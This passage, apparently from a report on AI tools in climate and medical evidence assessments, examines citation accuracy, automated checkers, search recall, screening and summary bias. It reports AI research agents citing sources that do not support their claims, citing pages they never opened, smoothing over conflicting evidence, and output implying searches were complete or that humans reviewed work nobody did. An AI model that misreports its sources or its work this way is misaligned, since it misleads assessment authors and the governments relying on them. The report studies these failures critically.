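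The rate of quotation errors has not improved since the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated it at 25.4%, but the lower estimate in the new analysis comes from a change of method. Some studies reported only how many references they had checked, and authors often cite a reference more than once. The new analysis adjusts for this, and the same adjustment lowers the 2015 estimate to 17.0%.

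Individual studies varied so widely that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. Most examined original research articles and few looked at reviews, so the rate for assessments could differ. The IPCC's Working Group I volume has 14,000 references, which allows a rough estimate. If each was cited 1.56 times, as in the medical studies, and 8% of these quotations were seriously wrong, the volume would contain about 1,750 serious errors. The true number may be much lower, because chapter scientists and reviewers check the text. A language model's draft should be judged against the error rate of human-written assessments, rather than expected to have no errors.

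### Using a second model to check support

Comparing thousands of claims with their sources by hand is slow, so most audits of AI-written text use a second model to check them. This model takes a claim and a passage and classifies whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, compared five checkers with human labels on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages:

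| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

Lenient checkers miss many errors, and strict ones reject many sound citations. When the team ran all five checkers on the same AI-written answers, the share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On a sample of 300 cited sentences, three of the checkers mostly agreed about which citations were sound. But another checker found no fault with 60% to 80% of the citations that one checker flagged. A published rate of unsupported citations therefore means little unless we know which checker produced it.

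Goo and colleagues suggest using known errors to set the threshold for flagging citations. Suppose experts have labelled 99 citations as unsupported, and the checker scores each one, with lower scores for weaker support. The team then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of those 99 scores. If new errors resemble the labelled ones, the next error is equally likely to fall into any of 100 positions in the ranking, so the rule has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

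This guarantee holds only if the errors used to set the threshold resemble the ones the rule must catch. When the team set the threshold with easy errors, which paired a claim with the wrong passage from the right paper, the rule caught only 37% of harder errors, in which the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. A busy author would probably miss these errors too. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee but gives people more flags to review.

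Newer models are good at detecting citation errors when given the right passage. Liu and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a set of 1,453 citations with the relevant passages. Researchers had deliberately introduced errors into about two-thirds of the citations. All eight models scored above 89 out of 100 at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, on a scale that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, but the best score for naming the type of error was 60. Scores were especially low, between 19 and 43, where the source supported only part of the claim. The models also tended to correct a wrong name in their reasoning and then judge the corrected sentence instead of the original.

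These errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In nearly half of the wrong citations, the passage contained nothing that supported the claim, and the models almost always detected this. A much smaller test had similar results. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested a system that drafts and checks papers. In all three repetitions, the system's citation checker flagged every citation that the researchers had pointed at the wrong paper and none of those they had left alone.

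Human judges disagree with each other, which limits how well any checker can score. Hirsch and colleagues had people and an automated method sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "no issues" and "insufficient citations". The method matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, but the annotators had disagreed on some sentences, and a third person chose the final label for those.

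Automated citation checks are particularly weak on tables and figures. When software extracts a table from a PDF, a number can move to the wrong row or lose its column heading, and a checker that reads only text misses data plotted in a figure. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, forbids its checking model from relying on unverified PDF tables alone to establish exact arithmetic. Long papers are also difficult to check. Goo and colleagues found that cutting the source off at a fixed length made the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times higher.

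Claims that rest on several papers are even harder to check. A checker that compares each sentence with one source at a time would reject the second sentence in the sea-level table, even though its two sources together support it. Many assessment findings rest on several sources like this, so an assessment team would need a checker that compares each sentence with all its cited passages together.

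### Audits of AI-written answers and reports

Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which tests whether the sources in a chatbot's answers to medical questions support its statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* reports that 50% to 90% of the answers from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. The figures for whole answers are higher partly because a single unsupported statement means the answer is not fully supported.

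*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit of research agents, in which 14 models wrote cited reports answering 130 research questions. Software extracted each claim and its link, fetched the page, and had a checking model judge the claim against it. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

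Even the best of these models left 23% of its claims unsupported, but that figure can't be fairly compared with the 8% rate of serious errors in medical publications. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as a failure even if the checker was merely uncertain. They also applied each link to all the preceding unlinked sentences in the passage, which may be more than it was meant to support. They calibrated the checker against only 50 to 100 human reviews. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark of 100 research tasks put citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Different checkers may explain much of the gap between the two tests. Developers have released stronger models since both.

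Comparisons within one audit are more reliable, because the checker stays the same. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls an agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while nearly all the links still worked. Agents that read more pages may also make more complicated claims, so volume may not be the only cause. The result is still worrying for assessments, whose chapters draw on hundreds of papers.

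Hirsch and colleagues traced where such errors arise by comparing the output of each stage in three open-source research agents with the material that stage had received. Such agents typically divide their work among several model runs. Some search and summarize pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and a main run assembles the report. The team counted missing citations as well as false statements as mistakes. Stages that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a stage that summarized all the pages from a search at once made mistakes in 62%.

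In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the main run. About 31% of that run's errors were content its notes did not support, and the rest were faulty citations. The team then told the main run to avoid uncited information and replaced the written notes with extracts from the original pages. These changes raised citation recall by about five percentage points without making the reports worse.

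Revision can undo good citations, which matters because an assessment goes through several drafts. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of seven supported claims when it revised a report. After another agent, Sonar, reviewed its own work, 68% of its reports had no citations left.

### Errors in extracted data

Errors are easier to count when a model's output is a table. In the Spanish plume test, the three tools filled in 17 columns for each of the 102 articles. One column recorded whether the article described a prefrontal trough, a band of low pressure ahead of a weather front. Only seven articles did. NotebookLM found six of them but also reported a trough in 33 articles that didn't describe one. Claude Code found four and made ten false reports, while Codex found one and made none. A count based on NotebookLM's table would have put troughs in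 39 articles instead of seven, making a rare feature look common.

Accurate quotations did not prevent studies from being cited for things they do not say. Each row included a supporting quotation, and every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the article. NotebookLM altered the wording in seven of 101. In a separate written synthesis, NotebookLM attributed to one article a sentence that appears only in a referee's comment on the manuscript. Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in an article, but someone still has to judge what it means.

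When a language model reports a wrong number, it is often a real number taken from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or statistic. Extracting results from other people's studies is a different task, but a model could easily make the same mistake there.

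Language models have many opportunities to misreport medical trials, because trial reports give results for several groups, outcomes and dates. Suppose a report gives an average for 100 patients with a standard error of 0.5, and a model records the 0.5 as a standard deviation. The pooling software then divides it by the square root of 100 to get a standard error of 0.05. Meta-analysis combines results across studies, and its simplest form weights each result by 1/(standard error)². The trial's weight therefore rises from 4 to 400, and it may dominate the pooled result that a WHO panel sees.

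### Answers about climate science

A chatbot can confuse concepts even when it draws on the right document. In an early test with IPCC reports, described in *Integrating artificial intelligence with expert knowledge in global environmental assessments*, Muccione, Vaghefi and colleagues (2024) asked ChatClimate, then running on GPT-4, whether climate change is accelerating. They asked once with only the sixth assessment's Synthesis Report and once with the other reports from that cycle. They judged both answers inaccurate because the chatbot confused acceleration with rate of change. A sea that rises by 4 mm every year is rising at a steady rate, not accelerating. Sea-level rise is the only change that the Synthesis Report concludes is accelerating.

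They also asked three chatbots how much of climate change is due to fossil fuels. Only ClimateQ&A gave the full magnitude of the emissions, while ChatClimate covered just the past decade. The test used only a handful of questions, the tools are now old, and some of the judges had helped to build ChatClimate, so the result is best read as an example of the problem, not a measure of how often it occurs.

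*Listen to the Context* (Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely models keep to the passages they receive. The researchers gave small models 334 open-ended climate prompts, along with short passages from a collection that included IPCC reports. GPT-4o split each answer into roughly 20 claims and checked each against the passages. The passages supported 30% of the claims from ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate science, compared with 48% for Llama 2 and 67% for Llama 3.1, both general models.

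ClimateGPT's training data seems to explain its low score. People wrote example answers and listed web pages as sources, and software then picked a single passage from those pages to go with each answer. In the largest group of examples, the passage supported only 43% of the claims, so the model in effect learned to make claims its sources did not support. When the team removed such examples and retrained the model, the share of supported claims rose to 57%.

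The full collection supported 61% of the original ClimateGPT's claims, about twice as many as the passages it had received, so many of the claims those passages did not support were not false. This is still a problem for an assessment author, because the source shown for a true claim may not contain it. The team only spot-checked GPT-4o's judgments, so the improvement is more certain than the exact percentages.

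A checker that looks for direct support works best for claims that a passage states directly. The IPCC weighed many papers to conclude that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will very likely weaken. The checker might mark a sentence like that as unsupported even if the experts had judged the evidence correctly.

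## Searches and screening that leave studies out

Checking a draft's citations does not reveal which studies the search missed, and nothing in the draft prompts anyone to look for them. To judge the risk of omissions, an author needs to know what the software searched and how it chose which studies to keep.

### Where a study can drop out

An assessment author might ask a research tool for evidence on drought and crop yields in South America. One relevant source could be a Brazilian state agency's report, written in Portuguese, on how drought has affected cassava harvests. The tool could leave out this report at any of five points.

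The search query is the first step that can leave studies out. In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, a model lists alternative terms for each concept in the question, then joins the alternatives with OR and the concepts with AND. A record must therefore match at least one term for every concept. If the crop terms include maize, wheat and soy but not cassava, the query misses a report that mentions only cassava, even if its other terms are good.

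This may be why model-written queries tend to work very well or not at all. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested such queries on 81 published reviews. On average, the queries found 62% of the studies the reviews had included, but 35 queries found every study and 18 found none. After the researchers improved the prompt that breaks a question into its elements, the average rose to 87%, and only three queries found none.

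A search can also miss a study because it isn't in the index, the collection of records that the software searches. ReviewPilot searches titles and abstracts in PubMed, arXiv and OpenAlex. If the agency's report is in none of them, ReviewPilot won't find it, however the query is worded.

Next, the software ranks the matches by estimated relevance. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses and kept 86 for testing. For the two hardest test questions, their best search tool's top 100 results contained fewer than 30% of the articles that the original reviewers had included and the team could match to PubMed records. One of these questions was about women's role in delivering water and sanitation programs, a role that article titles seldom mention.

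The tool then passes only the top of the list to the model. In MetaSyn, the best search tool found 84.2% of the right articles in its top 100 and 91.7% in its top 200. Commercial tools have similar limits. Elicit can gather up to 40,000 papers but synthesizes at most 200 in a report. Another product, Consensus, filters 1,500 papers and synthesizes the top 20, according to Chowdhary's comparison of tools in *AI for IPCC*, a research proposal.

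The last point at which a study can be left out is the inclusion decision, when a model compares each record with written criteria. ReviewPilot flags an exclusion for human review if it can't match the exclusion to a rule or can't find the excerpt the model gave as its reason. The record stays excluded in the meantime, so if nobody checks the flag, a study can be left out for an unconfirmed reason.

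### When an omission becomes an honesty failure

Leaving out a study is an honesty failure when the output implies that the search was complete. For example, a model might write "the literature agrees" after reading only 12 abstracts. No search finds everything, and authors who state which databases they searched, when, and with what query have not misled anyone by missing a study.

The output can also describe work that nobody did. A methods paragraph might say that a person reviewed every flagged exclusion when no one opened the list, or that a tool "reviewed 40,000 papers" when it gathered 40,000 and summarized 200.

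Omitted studies are particularly hard to detect in an IPCC chapter because its authors usually have no written search protocol. If a chatbot suggested some of the papers, its search index and cut-off date have shaped the chapter's evidence, but readers can't tell how.

### Recall, precision and what a loss costs

Medical papers call the recall of a search or screening step its sensitivity. Precision is the share of the kept records that are relevant. Many papers also report specificity, the share of irrelevant records that the step excludes.

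Suppose a search returns 20,000 records, of which 1,000 are relevant. A model keeps 1,500 records, including 950 of the relevant ones, and excludes the other 50 relevant records. Its recall is 95%, its precision is 63% (950 ÷ 1,500) and its specificity is 97% (18,450 ÷ 19,000).

The effect of leaving out 50 of 1,000 studies depends on which 50 are missing. Leaving out a random 50 barely changes the average result. For example, if the studies' estimates of crop loss have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average typically shifts by less than 0.1 points.

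But suppose all 50 missing studies come from one region that has only 100, so half of its evidence is missing. Suppose also that the missing studies found average crop losses of 20%, while all the others, in the region and elsewhere, averaged 10%. Leaving them out lowers the global average only from 10.5% to 10%, but it lowers the region's average from 15% to 10%. The region's government would then be planning for losses a third smaller than the full evidence shows, although recall is still 95%.

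Losses also accumulate across steps. Elicit advertises 95% recall for its search, 97% for screening abstracts and 99.5% for screening full texts. If each figure applies to the studies that survived the previous step, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.995, or about 92%, so about 83 of every 1,000 relevant studies are lost. These figures are the company's own, and Cochrane, which produces many of the reviews used in medicine, and three similar organizations warn in a joint statement that commercially driven AI tools are often opaque about their limitations and poorly validated (Flemyng, 2025).

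### Asking a chatbot to find studies

Models have done much worse at finding studies than at screening an existing list. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed 19 studies that compared generative AI with people. In the three that tested searching, the AI missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies, with a median of 91%. The tools were early versions of ChatGPT, Bing AI and Perplexity, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how current tools perform.

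In the largest of the three tests, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write database queries for 112 searches. The queries missed 68% of the relevant studies with one wording of the prompt and 92% with another.

Newer research agents, which search repeatedly, have also had low recall. *TaxoBench* (2026) tested whether seven agents could find the papers that experts had cited on the same topics. The best found 20.9% of them. Three more recent agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. Experts choose what to cite, so not every missing paper was essential. Still, an author who used one of these agents alone would have started without most of the papers a specialist had cited.

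Models can leave relevant studies out of a report even after their search has found them. In MetaSyn, the agent GPT-Researcher retrieved 72.3% of the relevant articles, but its final reports listed only 30.3%. Even when Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the relevant articles and set no limit on how many its report could list, it listed 48.0% of them on average. GPT-5.4 is no longer a leading model, and the test used only titles, years and abstracts. But a reference list that looks selective and sensible may omit half of the relevant studies the model received.

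Repeated searching can also produce a one-sided sample, even if every citation in the agent's report is accurate. An agent that first finds a study supporting a claim may search for similar ones, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any opposing evidence.

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order in which studies are ranked affects which ones agents open. They used 200 questions from medical reviews and scored each study from −1 to 1 according to which side of the question it supported. They then ran agents on the same sets of studies, ranking the supporting studies first in one run and the opposing ones first in another. The average score of the studies the agents opened differed by 0.24 between the two orders.

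The team's correction uses a second model to predict the scores of unopened studies. It then adjusts the average using the studies the agent opened, giving more weight to those it was unlikely to choose. This reduced the gap to 0.15. The method needs a fixed set of candidate studies and a log of the probability of each choice, so it cannot correct for studies missing from the index.

### Screening a fixed list

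Screening is a simpler task, because the model only has to decide whether each record meets the criteria. In the screening tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed, models wrongly excluded between 0% and 29% of relevant studies, with a median of 10%. They wrongly kept between 1% and 83% of irrelevant ones, with a median of 28%. The review's abstract swaps the labels on these two errors, so someone who reads only the abstract would think the models wrongly excluded a median of 28% of relevant studies.

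Instructing a model to be more inclusive when it screens studies can make it miss fewer relevant ones but keep more irrelevant ones. In a test by Tran and colleagues with 22,665 records, GPT-3.5 missed 13% of relevant studies and kept 48% of irrelevant ones under balanced instructions. When told to be more inclusive, it missed only 2% of relevant studies but kept 83% of irrelevant ones, so people would still have to read most of the list.

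Clark and colleagues judged most of the studies to be at high or unclear risk of bias, partly because the researchers who ran them already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts to improve the results. The review also treated human decisions as correct, so it would have marked a model wrong for finding a study that people had missed.

The most impressive result comes from otto-SR, a system described in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025). On 32,357 records from five reviews, it had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. Graduate-level researchers had a similar specificity (98.1%) but a recall of only 81.7%.

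Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and the reported spread suggests that it wrongly excluded none in about nine of the 12. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

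There are several reasons to be cautious:

- People resolved the disagreements and checked the output before the final analyses. The first abstract, which Price (2025), in *Research Article (preprint)*, reproduced, claimed that models could work "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". Neither phrase is in the revised abstract.
- The human comparison group was not the original Cochrane teams, so the 81.7% does not measure how well experienced reviewers screen.
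- Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, since otto-SR also updated the reviews.
- The underlying models may have seen the published reviews in training, which would make the task easier.
- Outsiders cannot readily repeat the test. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system had not been released publicly as of 2026.

Cochrane shortlisted nine of the 48 AI tools submitted to it, including otto-SR, according to slides from the National Academies. It scored otto-SR 7 out of 10 for alignment with guidelines on responsible AI use. The top-ranked tools were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge.

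In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) had GPT-5 rank 144,120 abstracts from the searches behind 25 Cochrane reviews, to see whether people could safely skip the lower part of the list. The top 15% contained 79.4% of the main publications that the reviews had included and 65.1% of the supplementary ones, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. But people would have had to read 96% of the abstracts to find every included publication. The team could not explain why the model ranked some included publications so low.

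These results don't necessarily conflict. Otto-SR made a separate decision about each record, whereas GPT-5 produced a ranking from a single type of prompt. Sung and colleagues also judged the ranking by its worst-placed publication, while the otto-SR result is a median, which gives little information about its worst review.

Recall depends on the whole procedure as well as the model. In MetaSyn, a system that used GPT-5.4 to write its own criteria and then screen titles and abstracts kept only 49.0% of the relevant articles its search had found. An assessment team can therefore learn little about one set-up from the recall of another, even if both use the same model. All these tests used medical or other published reviews with written criteria, and an IPCC author searching for evidence on a broad question may not have such criteria.

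### Which studies go missing

A search with high recall can still leave a serious gap if the model misses some kinds of studies more than others. There is some evidence that models favor well-known researchers. Zhao and colleagues examined the real references in papers that also contained fabricated ones, since a model had probably suggested some of both. These real references went more often to productive, highly cited researchers than the references in comparable papers did. The team calls this evidence suggestive. Papers with fabricated references tend to come from less experienced researchers, who might cite famous names more often even without a model.

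The choice of tool can also change how recent the evidence is. About 34% of the studies retrieved by OpenAI's Deep Research were from the past five years, compared with 45% for the medical research system in *DeepER-Med* (2026). These percentages don't show which mix is better, because a question about a new vaccine needs newer papers than one about long-term sea-level records.

Even before anyone uses a model, the IPCC seldom cites work in languages other than English, and it requires an English abstract or summary when it does. According to its background paper, the models used to search by meaning represent non-English text less well, and models trained mainly on literature from the Global North may not recognize the significance of impacts specific to other regions. The resulting omissions, like the losses in the crop example, would be concentrated in particular places.

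A tool that relies on free articles can't read every study in full. Of the 140,585 articles in MetaSyn's collection, 57% had full text in PubMed Central, a free archive. A tool limited to that archive would have at most an abstract for the other 43%, and might wrongly exclude a study whose abstract doesn't mention the relevant outcome.

Databases often lack grey literature, such as agency reports and theses. A search will also miss much Indigenous knowledge, which people pass on orally and never record. According to the IPCC's background paper, material such as community case studies and grey literature made up only a small fraction of the evidence in past assessments. A better search could find more of the written material, but it would not replace talking to the people who hold the knowledge, or give authors permission to use it. The same paper notes that treating Indigenous knowledge as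 data to extract can detach it from the context that gives it meaning.

### Retracted papers

A search can also return a study that should no longer count as sound evidence. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths among COVID-19 patients. The WHO paused its trial of the drug three days later. Within two weeks of publication, three of the study's authors retracted it because they could not vouch for the data.

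A copy of a study saved before its retraction does not include the retraction notice. If a retrieval system indexed that copy, or stored the notice as a separate document, it could give a model the results without the notice. A model answering without retrieval has a similar problem, since its training text may contain many early reports of the finding and fewer of the retraction.

Software can reduce the risk of relying on retracted papers by checking each paper's DOI against a database of retractions. Because an assessment takes years, a team should check when it selects the papers and again before publication. It also needs to trace where it used a retracted result. Deleting the reference does not remove the study's numbers from a pooled estimate, and an earlier meta-analysis that has not been retracted may still include the study.

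### What human searches miss

People also miss many studies. The researchers compared with otto-SR had a recall of 81.7%. Clark and colleagues report a test by Issaiy and colleagues in which non-experts wrongly excluded 38% of relevant studies and ChatGPT excluded 5%, though ChatGPT kept far more irrelevant ones (35% against 2%).

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models on Cochrane reviews. On a development set of 800 records, the best model had 100% recall and the best person had 77.5%. The researchers used this set to choose their prompts, which favors the models. They also balanced the set between relevant and irrelevant records. Relevant records are rare in most real searches, so a model's precision would probably be lower there.

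AI tools can also cover more literature than any author team could read. Chowdhary cites an AI-assisted map of research on removing carbon dioxide from the air that found 28,976 studies, three to four times as many as earlier counts. In their talk *The Role of AI in IPBES Assessments and Biodiversity Literature Analysis*, Krug and Ruch (2026) describe the promise of working with several million references in many languages, but say it is uncertain how reliably the tools can do this. A model that reads Portuguese could help an English-speaking author find and judge the cassava report, if someone has added the report to the index.

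The alternative to using a model is often a less complete search by hand. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, calls the current way of doing reviews "not sustainable going forward". For the IPCC, an imperfect tool could still add studies if authors use it alongside their own searches. The danger is greater if the tool replaces those searches or excludes studies without human review.

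Chowdhary plans to test an automated search on past IPCC reports, aiming to find at least 90% of the papers they cite. This would be closer to a real assessment than the medical tests. But the IPCC's reference lists are selective, so high recall would mainly show that the tool finds the papers IPCC authors found. Experts would still have to judge whether any papers the reports didn't cite were relevant.

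### Stopping rules and random checks

When software ranks records by relevance, reviewers can save time by reading from the top and stopping before the end. A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 100. This rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't ensure that few relevant studies are left unread. If 1% of the remaining records are relevant and randomly distributed, the chance that the next 100 are all irrelevant is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 5,000 records left, reviewers could stop with about 50 relevant studies unread.

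A random check of the excluded records gives a firmer answer. Suppose a person checks n of them at random and finds no relevant studies. If a share p of the excluded records were relevant, the chance of this would be about (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p, with 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, rechecked 50 randomly chosen records that it had not selected and found no eligible studies. With a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the unselected records could still have been eligible, and the review acknowledges that the check does not establish perfect recall. Its search also found 145 of 146 eligible studies that were already known. This doesn't independently measure recall either, because the search terms were chosen partly by looking at known studies that the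 search had initially missed.

A larger sample helps, but the number needed can be high. Suppose a team has found 300 relevant studies and excluded 10,000 records. If it checks 300 of the excluded records and finds no relevant studies, there could be about 100 among the 10,000, so recall might be as low as 75% (300 ÷ 400). To be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the team would have to check about 1,700 excluded records and find no relevant studies.

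This guarantee holds only if the person checking can recognize a relevant study and the team fixes the sample size in advance, because repeating the test until a sample passes makes a false pass more likely. The result also covers only records that the search retrieved. If the index never contained the cassava report, sampling the exclusions will not reveal that it is missing.

A random sample of excluded records can miss wrongly excluded studies when they are concentrated in one region or language. If only 200 of the 10,000 excluded records are in Portuguese, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. An assessment team worried about that literature should sample it separately or have someone who reads Portuguese check all 200 records.

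## Summaries that hide disagreement

A draft can include every relevant study, cite each one accurately and still overstate how much the studies agree. Checking the references or searching for more studies will not reveal this error.

A language model may hide disagreement between studies by reporting the majority result as though it were the only one, or by counting studies when it should weigh them. It may merge two contradictory findings into one sentence that makes them seem to agree. It may also favor what it learned in training over what the documents say, or adopt a view that its user has signalled.

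### Ten studies that disagree

Suppose ten studies test whether covering soil with straw mulch raises maize yields. Seven small studies each find a 10% gain, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The other three are large randomized trials that each find no gain, with a standard error of 1 point.

Counting each study as a vote gives seven to three in favor of mulching. This method ignores the studies' size and quality, and it can miss real effects. If mulching worked but each study had only a 40% chance of detecting the effect, adding studies would make the count more misleading, because the chance that most of them would find an effect would fall from 17% with ten studies to 6% with fifty.

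A weighted average gives precise studies more influence. Simple meta-analysis weights each study by 1/(standard error)², which gives each small study a weight of 1/16 and each large trial a weight of 1. The three large trials therefore make up 87% of the total weight, and the weighted average gain is 1.3%.

This rule assumes that all ten studies measure the same true effect. When results differ by more than chance would explain, reviewers often assume that the true effect varies from study to study. They estimate the variance of the true effects, τ², and weight each study by 1/((standard error)² + τ²). Here a common method gives a τ² of about 11.4, which makes the weights much more equal. The seven small studies then get just over half the total weight, and the average gain rises to 5.1%.

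| Method | What the draft would report |
|---|---|
| Count of votes | Most studies find that mulching raises yields. |
| Weighted average, one true effect | Mulching raises yields by 1.3% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.3%). |
| Weighted average, varying effect | Mulching raises yields by 5.1% (95% interval 2.4% to 7.9%). |
| Statement of the split | Seven small studies found gains of about 10%. Three large randomized trials found none, and each makes a gain above about 2% unlikely. |

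Two standard methods give estimates that differ fourfold, and no study found either figure. A model could report any of the first three rows and correctly cite all ten papers. The weights also don't account for study quality. If the small studies compared mulched fields with poorer fields nearby, their 10% may have nothing to do with mulch, and weighting by precision won't correct that. A government would learn only from the last row that the better evidence points the other way.

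### Tests against medical reviews

Real reviews also risk hiding disagreement when they pool results. One Cochrane review pooled two-year results from two trials of a cholera vaccine. The vaccine cut cases by 76% in one trial and 45% in the other, and the pooled estimate was 64%. The review reported both results beside the average, so readers could see the gap.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviewers when given the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

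The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60%. All the models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they tended not to give. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong.

One of these 53 was about schools that tested pupils daily after contact with a COVID-19 case instead of sending them home for ten days. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain, because staff test results were missing for many schools and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". A minister could wrongly conclude from that answer that the evidence shows daily testing is as safe as isolation.

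DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study, on its own, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a lack of skepticism toward weak studies. Counting the studies on each side instead of pooling their data would produce the same pattern, since several trials that are each too small to show an effect may show one clearly together. The pattern is also partly built into the test, because DeepSeek V3 judged what each study showed. If it misread a study, that could lower both its score and the measured agreement between the studies and the reviewers.

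Prompting the models to grade each study's design did not remove the pattern, and it lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### Smoothing and its opposite

Newer systems still smooth over mixed evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems on general research questions, many of them about AI. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judging model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the report had left out or played down enough to mislead.

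Depending on the question set, 25–27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Part of the cause is that agents often do not read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest they relied on search results, which may not include a paper's caveats or contrary findings. The team then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence:

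| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Claude Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

One conclusion in the web-search reports was that AI systems should protect old knowledge softly and never freeze it, even though the cited papers included successful examples of freezing. When given the documents and the instructions, the model listed both approaches.

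*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models by having them write short reports from web pages that disagreed on contested questions. When the models had no instructions about balance, about half of the claims in their reports that one page supported or partly supported were contradicted by at least one other page. Detailed rules for handling conflict barely changed the overall score. But the measure can penalize honest writing, because a report that attributes one view to source A and the opposite view to source B can be counted as making two contested claims.

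Listing both sides is not always enough, either. A draft that called the evidence on mulching "mixed" would hide that the large trials are much stronger. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested for both faults using 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts from medical and biological papers. In 780 of the questions, the findings conflicted and nothing in the abstracts could explain why.

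On average, the eight models recognized 51% of these real conflicts. They wrongly attributed 35% to differences in study conditions, such as cell type. An assessment that repeated this error would say that the effect depends on circumstances when it is actually in dispute.

The models then had to give the best-supported conclusion and mention the opposing findings. Even when the researchers told them the conflict was real, they matched the human reviewers' choice in only 4% to 34% of cases. In 69% of the failures, the model had not settled on any conclusion.

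That result probably overstates the problem. It is hard to tell from a few abstracts which finding is right, and an assessment panel might reasonably decline to decide. On one question, about how a heart hormone affects a kidney enzyme, the reference answer was inhibition, although two rat studies in the set reported stimulation. Several of the models also ran with little or no reasoning before answering.

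### When expectation outweighs the documents

A model may have the right documents and still give the answer that its training makes more plausible. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) describes a puzzle built to isolate this. Twelve fictional laboratories repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident reversed all the results in some laboratories' records, so that increases appeared as decreases. The model had to work out which records were reversed. The solution that best fitted the clues matched 23 of the 24, while a rival matched 22 but made the results look more like textbook biology.

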